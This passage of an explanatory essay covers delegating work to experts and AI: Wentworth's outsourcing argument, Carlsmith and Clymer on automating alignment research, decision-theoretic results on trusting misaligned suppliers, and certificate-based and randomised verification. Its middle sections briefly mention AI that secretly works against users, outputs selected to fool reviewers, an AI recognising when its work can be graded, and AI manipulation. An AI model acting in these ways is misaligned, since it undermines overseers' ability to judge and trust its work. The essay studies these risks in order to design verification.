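Better interfaces are a partial remedy. Wentworth describes an aeroplane with identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident as they came in to land, until someone put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Similarly, a program could show a reminder before each of a model's answers that the text may not match reality. But an interface can do little to explain ideas that make sense only to people who have first learned several others.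 The designer must also know which mistakes clients are likely to make, so somebody still needs the expertise.

His main remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject themselves, and even partial gains help. If the boss had thought about ways a model can fail besides deception, he would have been more likely to notice the mistake, though still far from certain to. The sketch supports this better than it supports Wentworth's more pessimistic remarks, because the client only needs to know what "perpendicular" means, not how to draw well.

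### Is it easier to recognise good work than to do it?

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected that it did not address the main reason for hope, which is that validating an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argued, open debate would not work at all, and someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer accepted some of Wentworth's worries, though. An AI could be trained to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but people who cannot judge alignment research could not easily test whether that training had carried over to alignment research. And a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and get reckless plans back. The reviewer still thought outsourcing could help somewhat if people took one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal and had strong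 safeguards against deception.

Others objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much, because people successfully outsource thinking all the time. Most white-collar jobs consist of it, and no chief executive could do all the work of designing a phone or an airliner alone. He answered that in most such cases the client could have done any given piece of the work, is buying something standardised like a simple will, or only wants to keep up appearances. Where clients cannot judge the work, he put more trust in other experts, who can often tell when a colleague is getting it wrong. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

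Being able to recognise a bad result makes up for a client's lack of expertise only if the client can afford to try again or pays only for success. One reader suggested that a client needs no expertise if success is easy to see. For example, President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without knowing how to build a rocket. But when Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of his customers, noticing that it was slow and buggy was not enough. He could not tell in advance which programmers were competent, and he could not afford to pay one after another to build the whole app.

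How the supplier produced the work also matters. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build an AI that can do alignment research, points out that selecting for ideas that look promising to a reviewer also selects for ideas that fool the reviewer. A client may well spot the flaws in a single honest proposal, but if he picks the most convincing of ten thousand, he may end up with the one whose flaws he is least able to see.

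In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that people can judge the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. A reader can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and how their colleagues reviewed it. Most judgements combine the two approaches. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because he doubts that Bob could make up such a story. The same alibi would prove little if Bob were superintelligent. A manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones, which is good enough if she has other evidence that the employee is honest.

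With an AI, people can gather this sort of evidence by experiment. If they can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train the AI on the first level and use its results on the second as a guide to how it might do on the third. Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, where people have no experiment or proof to settle a question and can only think and argue. He considers humanity's record of judging such work fairly weak, and some alignment research is conceptual.

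Carlsmith would therefore have AI systems automate the experimental part of alignment research first, and then use them to test ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities could reach them with its help. He is discussing AI as good as the best human researchers, not far better, and he treats AI that secretly works against its users as a separate, harder case. A commenter on his essay notes that developers can ultimately measure whether AI is becoming more capable by things like revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether it is aligned.

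In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer (2025) responds to the worry that an AI will learn its graders' mistakes. He suggests that graders reward good ways of improving beliefs, even when they don't know the right answer. They would check whether the AI responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would also choose questions they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns. Developers could then train an AI only on data from before a certain year and check whether it forecasts later events or rediscovers later findings. Clymer says this works only if the AI already makes a roughly honest effort and keeps doing so as its work gets harder, because otherwise it may just learn to seem reasonable.

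In the discussion that followed, one critic said that the real danger was subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer replied that graders could train an AI to look for subtle mistakes, insofar as they can find such mistakes themselves. This does not address the mistakes no grader would find. Another objection was that an AI might know when people can grade its work. To prevent this, developers would have to withhold so much knowledge from it that it might become useless for many kinds of research.

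Both sides agree that clients who know more can outsource more. Wentworth's critics think people can usually recognise a good idea they could not have come up with, but he doubts this when the work is new and nobody has standardised it. Carlsmith's and Clymer's arguments also require that success on work people can judge is a good guide to success on work they can't. Everyday experience supports the critics when results are easy to see, as with the moon landing, but supports Wentworth when they are not. Even the group theorists, themselves experts, took years to realise that Mason's manuscript was incomplete.

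### Can one think for oneself by choosing whom to trust?

People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning may still want to choose the expert for themselves. Elijah Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* that they cannot do even this, because specialists in one field can no longer judge arguments in another. Nguyen accepts that premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. He distinguishes *direct autonomy*, which is understanding the reasons for one's beliefs, from *delegational autonomy*, which is deciding for oneself whom to trust when one cannot understand. The opposite of both is intellectual servility, or accepting claims to authority at face value. Someone who cannot follow the physics but trusts physicists because reactors work has their own reason for that trust.

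Having such a reason allows people to change their minds. Someone who memorised from an old textbook that egg yolks are bad for you will go on believing it whatever nutritionists discover later. Nguyen imagines a field called Jungian macroeconomics, with its own departments and journal, which a layman at first trusts. If all the fields that draw on it start to fail their litmus tests, he can stop trusting it without being able to assess any of its arguments. This control is crude, because he cannot tell which of the field's claims are wrong. He can also misread the signs. Nguyen cites the view that nutrition science reverses itself so often that laymen have good evidence against trusting it, but an honest field correcting its mistakes might look much the same from outside.

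Millgram also worries that specialists do not reason as their clients would. Nguyen grants that a perfect copy of oneself would be an ideal delegate in one respect. People already rely on their own past conclusions after forgetting the reasoning, and this does not seem to make them less autonomous. Nguyen, for example, still relies on his decision more than a decade ago that something was deeply wrong with Hegel's philosophy, though he has forgotten why he reached it. But he calls himself "lousy at accounting", and he trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant does *not* think as he does.

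Millgram wants philosophers to translate between fields so that experts can understand more of one another's work. Nguyen thinks this would increase direct autonomy, but that people also want *management autonomy*, his term for control over how whole fields fit together. He says this requires treating each field as a closed unit. A hospital director who tried to follow every specialist's reasoning would have little time left to notice that two departments were giving one patient drugs that should not be combined.

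## When is it rational to let another agent decide?

A client who has found a supplier still has to decide how much to leave to them. Decision theory gives an exact answer for idealised agents. To apply it, the client needs to say how the supplier's opinion is likely to vary with the facts, but does not need to know what that opinion is.

Suppose a patient has chest pain that comes from either his heart or his lungs. These two possibilities are the *states*. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and the patient's credence in each state is 50%. A doctor is about to read his scan. He thinks that if the trouble is in his heart, she will be 80% confident that it is, and that if it is in his lungs, she will be 90% confident of that. An *option* is anything he could choose, described by its payoff in each state. Treating the heart has a payoff of 1 if the trouble is there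 and −1 if it is not, and treating the lungs has the reverse payoffs. The *expected payoff* of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by someone's credence in each state.

If the patient chooses for himself, either treatment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If he lets the doctor choose and the trouble is in his heart, she expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from treating the heart and −0.6 from treating the lungs, so she treats the heart. If the trouble is in his lungs, she expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from treating the heart and 0.8 from treating the lungs, so she treats the lungs. She picks the right treatment either way, so the patient's expected payoff from delegating is 1. The medical story is an illustration, but the numbers come from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which is about when people should delegate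 decisions to AI systems.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

The best-known theories of deference are about beliefs. The *Reflection* principle tells a client to adopt the expert's credences on learning what they are:

P(A | the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(A), for every claim A.

Here P is the client's credence and ρ is one set of opinions the expert might have. If the weather service says there is a 70% chance of rain, the client should become 70% confident of rain.

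The patient cannot follow this rule. He thinks the doctor will be 80% confident of heart trouble only if he has it, so if he hears her say "80%", he should become certain that he does. The doctor does not draw this conclusion from her own opinion because she is unsure that she has read the scan correctly. In the model, she is only 80% sure that 80% is the right reading. Philosophers call an expert *modest* if she is less than certain that her opinions are the ones to follow, and even the best-informed person in a room may well be modest in this sense.

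In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why Reflection fails for every modest expert. A client who supposes that the expert's opinions are ρ must, under that supposition, be certain that they are. But a modest expert who holds those opinions is not certain of this, so the client cannot agree with her about everything, which Reflection requires. Reflection would therefore absurdly forbid deferring to anyone who might be modest.

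A popular repair, *New Reflection*, tells the client to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that hers were the expert opinions:

P(A | the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(A | the expert's credences are ρ).

This works for the patient. If someone told the doctor that 80% was the right reading, she too would become certain that his heart was the problem.

But New Reflection is too weak. A second doctor might be only 20% confident of heart trouble when the patient has it, and 80% confident when he does not. If she learned that her reading was the right one, she would also become certain of the truth, so a patient who defers to her satisfies New Reflection. Yet she always picks the wrong treatment, and letting her choose has an expected payoff of −1. Dorst and colleagues call such a person an anti-expert. Her opinion would be very useful to a patient who could hear it and do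 the opposite, but he should not let her decide.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to give them "power of attorney". For any set of options, the client expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing for itself. They assume the expert wants what the client wants.

This test covers every possible decision, so a client cannot apply it case by case. They show that it is equivalent to a condition on the client's opinions, called *total trust*:

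E[X | the supplier's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

E is the client's expectation, and X is any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of an operation. When the client learns that the supplier expects X to be at least t, the client must also expect X to be at least t. Unlike Reflection, this does not require them to agree on a number.

The patient totally trusts the first doctor. Take any quantity that is higher if the trouble is in his heart. Her expectation of it is also higher in that case. If he learns that her expectation is at least t, there are two possibilities:

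- This rules out lung trouble. He is then certain of heart trouble, while she is only 80% confident of it, so he expects more than she does.
- This rules out nothing. Then t is no higher than what she would expect if the trouble were in his lungs. In that case she would be only 10% confident of heart trouble, and he is at 50%, so he again expects more.

The same reasoning applies to quantities that are higher if the trouble is in his lungs. So he never expects to lose by letting her choose. For instance, if a heart operation would leave him better off by 1 when he needs it and worse off by 5 when he does not, she would refuse it in both cases. He would have refused it too, so delegating leaves him no worse off.

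Total trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate every decision. One half of the proof shows that if trust fails, there is some decision the client should not delegate. Suppose that, on learning that the supplier expects X to be at least 10, the client would expect X to be only 6. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed sum just under 10. If the sum is close enough to 10, the supplier will take X exactly when it expects X to be at least 10, and the fixed sum otherwise. The client expects X to be worth only 6 in the cases where the supplier takes it, so the client would expect to do better by taking the fixed sum every time.

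The other half starts from a decision the client would rather make for itself, and shows that total trust must have failed. If the client totally trusts the supplier, the client's expectation of any quantity lies within the range of expectations the supplier might have. So if the client expects some fixed option to beat "whatever the supplier picks", then in at least one state the supplier expects this too. This is possible because a modest supplier is unsure what the expert thinks, so it can expect its favourite option to do better than a policy of following the expert. In some state, the gain the supplier expects from its favourite option over this policy is at its largest, t. Wherever the supplier expects that same option to gain t, it picks the option, so the gain is zero. The client, on learning that the supplier expects a gain of at least t, therefore expects none, which contradicts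 total trust.

The condition has to cover quantities, because trusting someone about every claim is not enough. In *Evidence*, an earlier paper, Dorst proposed a similar principle for claims, that if you learn the expert is at least 70% confident of something, you should be too. He conjectured that a version extended to conditional claims would justify delegating every decision. Husic and Fitelson, two of his later co-authors, found a counterexample by computer. The client gives three states credences of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The supplier's opinions depend on the state, but it always expects to gain from the bet, by 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so it always accepts. The client expects to lose 0.26, so it should not let the supplier decide, even though it trusts the supplier about every claim.

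### Even a supplier who favours the truth can fail

Total trust also limits the ways in which a supplier can doubt itself. Dorst and colleagues compare two suppliers who are nearly identical. There are again three states, and the client thinks them equally likely. These are the suppliers' credences, in sixteenths:

| True state | First supplier's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 | Second supplier's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 |
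|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 4 | 8, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 3 | 6, 8, 2 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 8 | 4, 4, 8 |

Both suppliers always consider the true state the most likely, but the client can totally trust only the first. A bet that pays 5 in state 1, loses 1 in state 2 and loses 10 in state 3 shows why. Both suppliers refuse it in states 1 and 3. In state 2 the first supplier expects a loss and refuses, but the second expects a gain of (6 × 5 − 8 × 1 − 2 × 10) ÷ 16, or one-eighth, and accepts, so it takes this bet only when the bet loses.

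In general, each opinion the supplier might hold must be an average of the other opinions it thinks the expert might hold and what it would think if it learned that its own opinion was the expert one. In state 2, learning this would make the supplier certain of state 2. The other two opinions in the table never make state 1 more than twice as likely as state 3, so no average of these three opinions can either. The first supplier's 5 to 3 is within that limit, but the second supplier's 6 to 2 exceeds it. A client could hardly detect such a small difference from outside, which is one reason to doubt that many real suppliers deserve to make *every* decision.

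Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the supplier's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if it gives people no incentive to misreport their estimates. Expecting this on only one measure is not enough. The Brier score, a popular measure, is based on the squared distance between a forecast and the truth. A client can expect a supplier to have the better Brier score on every claim and still not meet even the weaker conditions, such as New Reflection. So a good average score can be misleading when a decision depends on differences that barely affect the score.

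### Trusting a forecaster and still correcting her

Few people would let a weather forecaster manage their savings. Most deference is *local*, which means that it covers some questions and not others. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same theory, describes a forecaster called Alice who predicts whether it will rain. The client thinks the following about her:

| Alice's confidence in rain | How often she gives this forecast | How often it then rains |
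|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 time in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 times in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 time in 5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, the client is 40% confident of rain. If it learns only that Alice is *at least* 75% confident, it becomes 75% confident, as trust requires. But if it learns that she is exactly 75% confident, it becomes only 70% confident, because she is slightly overconfident at that level, so it violates Reflection even though it trusts her about rain.

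Suppose somebody offers a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $2.70 if it does not. The client has three ways to respond:

- *Decide alone.* At 40% confidence the bet has an expected loss of $1.22, so the client refuses and gets nothing.
- *Let Alice decide.* She accepts when she is 100% or 75% confident. The certain forecasts contribute 6.7 cents to the client's expected payoff. The 75% forecasts take away 3.7 cents, because the chance of rain is then too low for this bet. That leaves 3 cents.
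- *Hear her forecast, then decide.* The client accepts only when she is certain, and expects 6.7 cents.

Letting Alice decide is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the bet on rain pays. The client does even better by combining her forecast with what it knows about her. This requires more interaction than delegating, because Alice has to report her forecast and the client has to be present and able to use it. A client too busy for that can still let Alice decide.

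Alice need not be modest for this to work. Dorst and colleagues show that if an expert has no doubts about her own expertise, trusting her with *every* decision amounts to Reflection, but trusting her on a limited question does not. This is because "every decision" includes bets whose terms depend on her forecast. Suppose the bet above is void unless Alice gives a forecast of 75%. She would accept it, and the client would expect to lose. So the client should be wary of leaving bets to Alice if the people offering them already know her forecast.

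### When the supplier wants something else

So far the client and supplier have had the same aims. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and describe a supplier by its *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), its *alignment* (how closely its aims match the client's), and its *reach* (the range of options and problems open to it).

In one of their examples, a client must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Always opening it gives the client an expected payoff of 2. The supplier can look in a different box and learn one value that this box does not contain. A perfectly aligned supplier would use that information to raise the expected payoff to about 2.33. But this supplier also has a stake of its own in opening the box, equally likely to be worth +4 or −3 to it. It therefore sometimes opens the box when the client would want it closed, or the reverse,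 which lowers the client's expected payoff to about 1.92. The information adds 0.33 and the misalignment subtracts 0.42, so the client should decide for itself, though the margin is small.

Handing over *every* decision leaves much less room for misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove a theorem about suppliers who are certain of their own beliefs and aims, given a rich enough range of possible acts. Suppose the client learns what the supplier's beliefs and aims are. Delegating everything is rational only if, whatever they turn out to be, the supplier shares every preference between acts that the client would then have. The reason is much the same as with Alice's conditional bet. If they would disagree about any pair of acts, someone could offer that choice in a form that matters only when the supplier has those beliefs and aims. The supplier would then choose what the client does not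 want, and nothing in the other cases would make up for it.

Real clients and suppliers rarely agree this closely. But clients also rarely hand over every conceivable decision, and disagreement can be harmless when the class of decisions is narrow. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a client who is 50% confident of rain and a supplier with the same aims who will be either 60% or 40% confident. The client thinks the supplier is far too timid. If the supplier says 60%, the client will be sure that it will rain, and if the supplier says 40%, the client will be sure that it won't. Someone will offer the client a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price the client does not yet know.

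If the ticket costs 50 cents, the supplier buys it only when rain is coming. The client expects to gain 25 cents by delegating and nothing by deciding alone. If the ticket costs 10 cents, the supplier always buys it, as the client would have done. If it costs 90 cents, the supplier never buys it, and neither would the client. The client does not lose by delegating at any price. But if it heard the supplier say "60%", it would be sure of rain and want to buy the 90-cent ticket, which the supplier would not buy. So a client can be right to delegate a class of decisions even though it would overrule some of them if it knew what the supplier believed.

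People routinely rely on misaligned suppliers in this way. Herrmann and colleagues mention financial advisers who charge fees that their clients would rather not pay, and doctors who spend less time on a case than the patient would like. In such cases the client gains more from the supplier's skill than they lose from the misalignment. To judge this, the client needs a fair idea of the supplier's aims, which is harder to get when the supplier can choose what to reveal about them.

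### When the supplier faces different choices

A client often has to decide whether to delegate before it knows which problems will come up. It can compare its own average results with the supplier's over the problems it expects, and accept that the supplier will handle some of them badly. But the supplier may face different problems than the client would have. A good lawyer, for example, can reach settlements that nobody would offer to a person without a lawyer, but can also get a client into larger lawsuits.

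Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect with two people who have the same beliefs and aims, and who both open a box if its expected payoff is not negative. One of them, the client, can reach three boxes, and the other, the supplier, can reach those and two more.

| Box | Possible contents, equally likely | Expected payoff under the rule | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
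| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | 0 (left closed) | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Supplier only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Supplier only |

If each person faces one of their boxes at random, the client expects 0.67 on its own and 1.9 by delegating. The gain comes from the supplier facing better problems, not from greater wisdom. The client benefits from delegating as long as the supplier's fee is below 1.23. Even a supplier who tried to minimise the client's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than the client's best.

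Reach can also be a reason to keep a decision. If the two extra boxes had each contained −10 and 10, and the supplier liked to gamble, it would have had more ways to do harm. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI system might have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never have been in. A client could therefore totally trust a supplier's judgement on every problem and still be right not to delegate, because delegating would bring worse problems than the client would otherwise face.

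### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

A client who hears an expert's opinion but keeps the decision has to work out how much its own reasons should still count. Linda Zagzebski defends a *preemption* thesis, according to which someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should believe it too, and let the authority's belief replace all their own reasons for or against it. Supporters of the *total evidence* view reply that the authority's opinion is a weighty reason to be added to the others.

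The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and her patient about 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the doctor will be right on 27 of those and the patient on 7. The patient does best by siding with her every time, which makes him right 90% of the time. If he follows his own opinion in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, he will be right only 80% of the time.

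This is a good argument against splitting the difference, but it does not show that the patient's own opinion is worthless. The doctor is right in 63 of the 66 cases where she and the patient agree (about 95%), and in 27 of the 34 where they disagree (about 79%). Under preemption, he would be 90% confident in both cases. If a risky treatment is worth having only when the diagnosis is at least 85% likely to be right, he should accept it when they agree and refuse it when they disagree. Preemption would lead him to accept it both times. His opinion matters because he formed it independently. If the doctor has already taken his reasons into account, counting his opinion as well would count them twice, and his agreement would add nothing, like that of Goldman's disciple with the guru.

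Preemption also seems to leave people defenceless against absurd advice. A standard example is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. If her word replaces all his reasons, he has none left for refusing. One reply is that he may use those reasons to decide that she is not an authority on this question, since he is surer that 4,000 pills would harm him than that she is reliable. In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann argues that sounding outrageous is not by itself a reason to reject an expert's judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true. He thinks a supporter of preemption can still justify rejecting some of the false ones. This seems right. A layman should not reject the physicists' claim that moving clocks run slow just because it sounds outrageous. But a patient who uses what he knows about pills to judge the doctor's authority is already weighing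 his own evidence against hers, which is close to what the total evidence view recommends.

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, also criticises Zagzebski's thesis, which he calls a "Hobbesian approach". One objection of this kind is that people who replace their reasons with a bare verdict may lose some understanding. Grundmann has developed a full defence of preemption. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, he treats an expert's testimony as a reason to stop relying on one's own reasoning about the question, but laypeople can still examine the expert's authority.

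Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the dispute to AI systems that outperform human experts. He thinks the objections to preemption are stronger there, because a system may give a verdict without reasons and without the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's doubts. He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
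- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it is partly a compromise, because outside the four situations the user defers, much as Zagzebski would recommend. That may be an advantage, since most users cannot calculate how much weight their own opinion deserves but can apply a short list of exceptions.

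The formal theory suggests where each side is right. If a client obeys Reflection towards an expert on some question, its own view adds nothing once it has heard hers, and preemption is correct. If it only trusts her, as the client trusts Alice, it can still improve on what she says. In that case, preemption is a useful approximation for people who know too little about the expert to correct her.

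### What the Bayesian model assumes

All these results assume that the client and the supplier are ideal Bayesians, who have exact, consistent credences, revise them by the rules of probability, and choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. The theorem about total trust also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the supplier has exactly one set of opinions in each.

Herrmann and colleagues admit that real agents rarely fit this description. An AI system built from neural networks may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its preferences with the context, in which case it has no stable aims to compare with the client's. They defend the model as a standard for judging real decisions. They also argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify with transparent, rational agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones. The second argument is persuasive about delegating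 everything, but it gives little reason to trust opaque agents with narrower tasks. A client who knows how a Bayesian supplier handles one kind of problem can predict how it will handle similar ones, but a supplier whose preferences shift with the context might fail on a problem that looks just like those it has solved.

The model also assumes that the client knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone who relies on a mathematician's theorem is usually unsure about such a consequence, which an ideal Bayesian would already know. Garrabrant induction does not need this assumption, and its present prices come to match its expectations of later prices.

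The first example was easy because the patient had definite credences about what the doctor would think if the trouble were in his heart or in his lungs. That may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. Levy's objection to Goldman's calculation, that novices cannot estimate such numbers, applies here too. Under the theory, whether the choice is rational depends only on the patient's own beliefs, so it is still rational for him to let the doctor decide even if his credences are wrong and she is in fact the anti-expert.

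A client can sometimes learn the numbers from experience. Herrmann and colleagues describe a client who repeatedly faces the same kind of problem, tries both delegating and deciding alone, and gradually favours whichever has given better results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm converged on the better choice. This works for repeated, low-stakes decisions with visible results, such as whose restaurant recommendations to follow, but not for a single surgical operation.

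## When can a result be checked without redoing the work?

A patient facing a single operation cannot learn a surgeon's record by trial and error, but some clients can check the one result they need. Suppose a supplier reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. Two lines of arithmetic confirm it:

- 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

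The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor. The equation shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18.

The numbers 4 and −5 are a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a client confirm a result with far less work than it takes to produce it. A supplier can find them with Euclid's method, which divides one number by another, then divides the second number by the remainder, and so on. Here the remainders are 54, 36 and 18, and the supplier can work backwards through them to write 18 in terms of 252 and 198. The client doesn't need to know any of this. Euclid's method is so quick that the client saves little work here, but the client no longer has to trust the supplier.

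A supplier cannot produce a valid certificate for a wrong answer. If it claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 9, it cannot write 9 as a sum or difference of multiples of those numbers, because every such result is a multiple of 18. If it claims 36, it can write 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198.

### Programs that justify their answers

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that programs for complex tasks should always supply certificates. Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, had learned this from a mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. A program added to LEDA in 1991 tested whether a graph, meaning a network of points joined by edges, is *planar*, which means it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The program followed a method that experts knew to be correct, and it had passed tests on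 a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent in a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug.

A program can sometimes prove its answers in a way that users can easily check. Consider a program that tests whether a graph can be drawn without any lines crossing. If it can, the program can supply the drawing. If it can't, the program can point to one of two small patterns inside the graph: five points all joined to one another, or two groups of three points with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. A proof of only a few lines shows that neither pattern can be drawn without a crossing.

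The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that *every* non-planar graph contains one of these patterns. Programmers need this much harder theorem to know that a certificate will always exist, but users only have to understand why the pattern in front of them rules out a drawing without crossings. Mehlhorn adds in a set of slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a supplier can even keep its program secret and publish only the checker, the short program that tests certificates.

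A certificate protects the client against any cause of error, including faulty hardware. One version of the Pentium chip made division errors because an internal table was incomplete, and a proof that the user's program was correct would not have revealed this. But a certificate covers only one answer, and if the check fails, the client learns that something is wrong but still has no result.

By 2010 programmers knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but finding a good certificate can be hard even for simple tasks. Reading down a sorted list of names shows whether they are in order, but not whether any are missing. A faulty routine could return one name a thousand times and still pass the check for order. McConnell and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to check that two lists have the same contents is to sort them both, which is the work the client wanted to avoid.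 One solution is to prove that the routine moves items only by swapping pairs, since swaps cannot lose anything. Or the supplier could state where each item stood in the original list, and the client could tick off the positions.

### Checks that rely on chance

Some results need no certificate if the client will accept a tiny risk of error. Schools used to teach a check for multiplication called casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by 9. To check that 12 × 13 = 156, a pupil notes that 12 and 13 leave remainders of 3 and 4. These multiply to 12, which leaves 3, and 156 also leaves 3. But 165 leaves 3 too, so the check misses swapped digits. Choosing the divisor at random from a large set of prime numbers is more reliable, because a wrong answer passes only if the chosen prime divides the error, and few primes do.

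In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness to check the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The product has a million entries, and the schoolbook method needs 1,000 multiplications for each, or 10⁹ in all. There are faster methods, but all the known ones take more work than this test:

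1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column, x, of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by x, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x, and compare the two answers.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes a million multiplications, so the test takes about three million. If C is correct, the answers always match. If C is wrong, they match at most half the time. For example, if C is wrong in row 5, column 8, then changing the eighth coin toss from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the fifth number in the two answers by different amounts, so the answers cannot match for both values of that toss.

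A wrong product has at most one chance in 2²⁰, or about one in 1.05 million, of passing 20 tests, each using fresh coin tosses. The client does about 60 million multiplications for these tests, 6% of the schoolbook total.

The risk of error here comes from coins that the client tosses itself, so the check avoids the problem Levy raised, that novices cannot estimate the probabilities they would need to judge an expert. The supplier must commit to C before it sees the tosses, because if it knew x in advance, it could easily make up a false matrix that passes.

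### Cross-examining a supplier

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks. Their *program checker* tests a program's output on one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. The checker must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the output being tested is wrong. If that output is correct but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

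One of their examples is a program that decides whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers yes, the client can ask follow-up questions to find out which points correspond, and then compare the edges. If it answers no, there is no obvious proof to check, but the client can give the program a blind test. The client tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and asks whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs differ, a correct program will get this right every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue to the coin toss, so the program can only guess. After 20 correct answers, the client can be confident that the graphs differ without knowing how they differ.

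Clients who rent computers from a large provider often want to check many other kinds of computation. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, explain why the usual precautions can fail. A client can run a job on several machines and compare the results, but this helps only if the machines do not fail together. The client can also recheck a small sample, but will probably miss rare errors.

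*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a method in which the client questions the supplier. The method relies on a technique called the sum-check. Suppose the supplier claims that the values of 2x + xy + 3y add up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The supplier adds the two cases for y and sends the result, 5x + 3. The client checks that this gives 3 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1, which makes 11.
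2. The client picks a random value for x, say 7, for which 5x + 3 is 38. The supplier sends what the original formula becomes when x is 7, which is 14 + 10y. The client checks that the two cases for y, 14 and 24, make 38.
3. The client picks a random value for y, say 4, for which 14 + 10y is 54. It then works out the original formula for x = 7 and y = 4 and gets 54 as well.

If the supplier had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so unless the client happened to pick the crossing point, the supplier would now have to defend another false number, 45 instead of 38. This would repeat each round until the client did the last calculation itself. Walfish and Blumberg compare this to a lawyer whose questions leave a lying witness with fewer and fewer possible answers. The client saves no work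 with only two unknowns, but with 20 the sum has more than a million terms and the client needs only 20 short rounds.

To check a whole computation, the client treats it as layers of simple operations. The supplier's claim about the final output depends on a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the client has. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the following about the two sides:

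- The supplier runs the computation and answers the questions. Its total work is at most polynomial in the size of the computation, which means that it does not grow exponentially.
- The client's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of layers.
- An honest supplier always convinces the client. A dishonest one succeeds at most half the time, however powerful its computers are, and the client can repeat the process to lower the risk.

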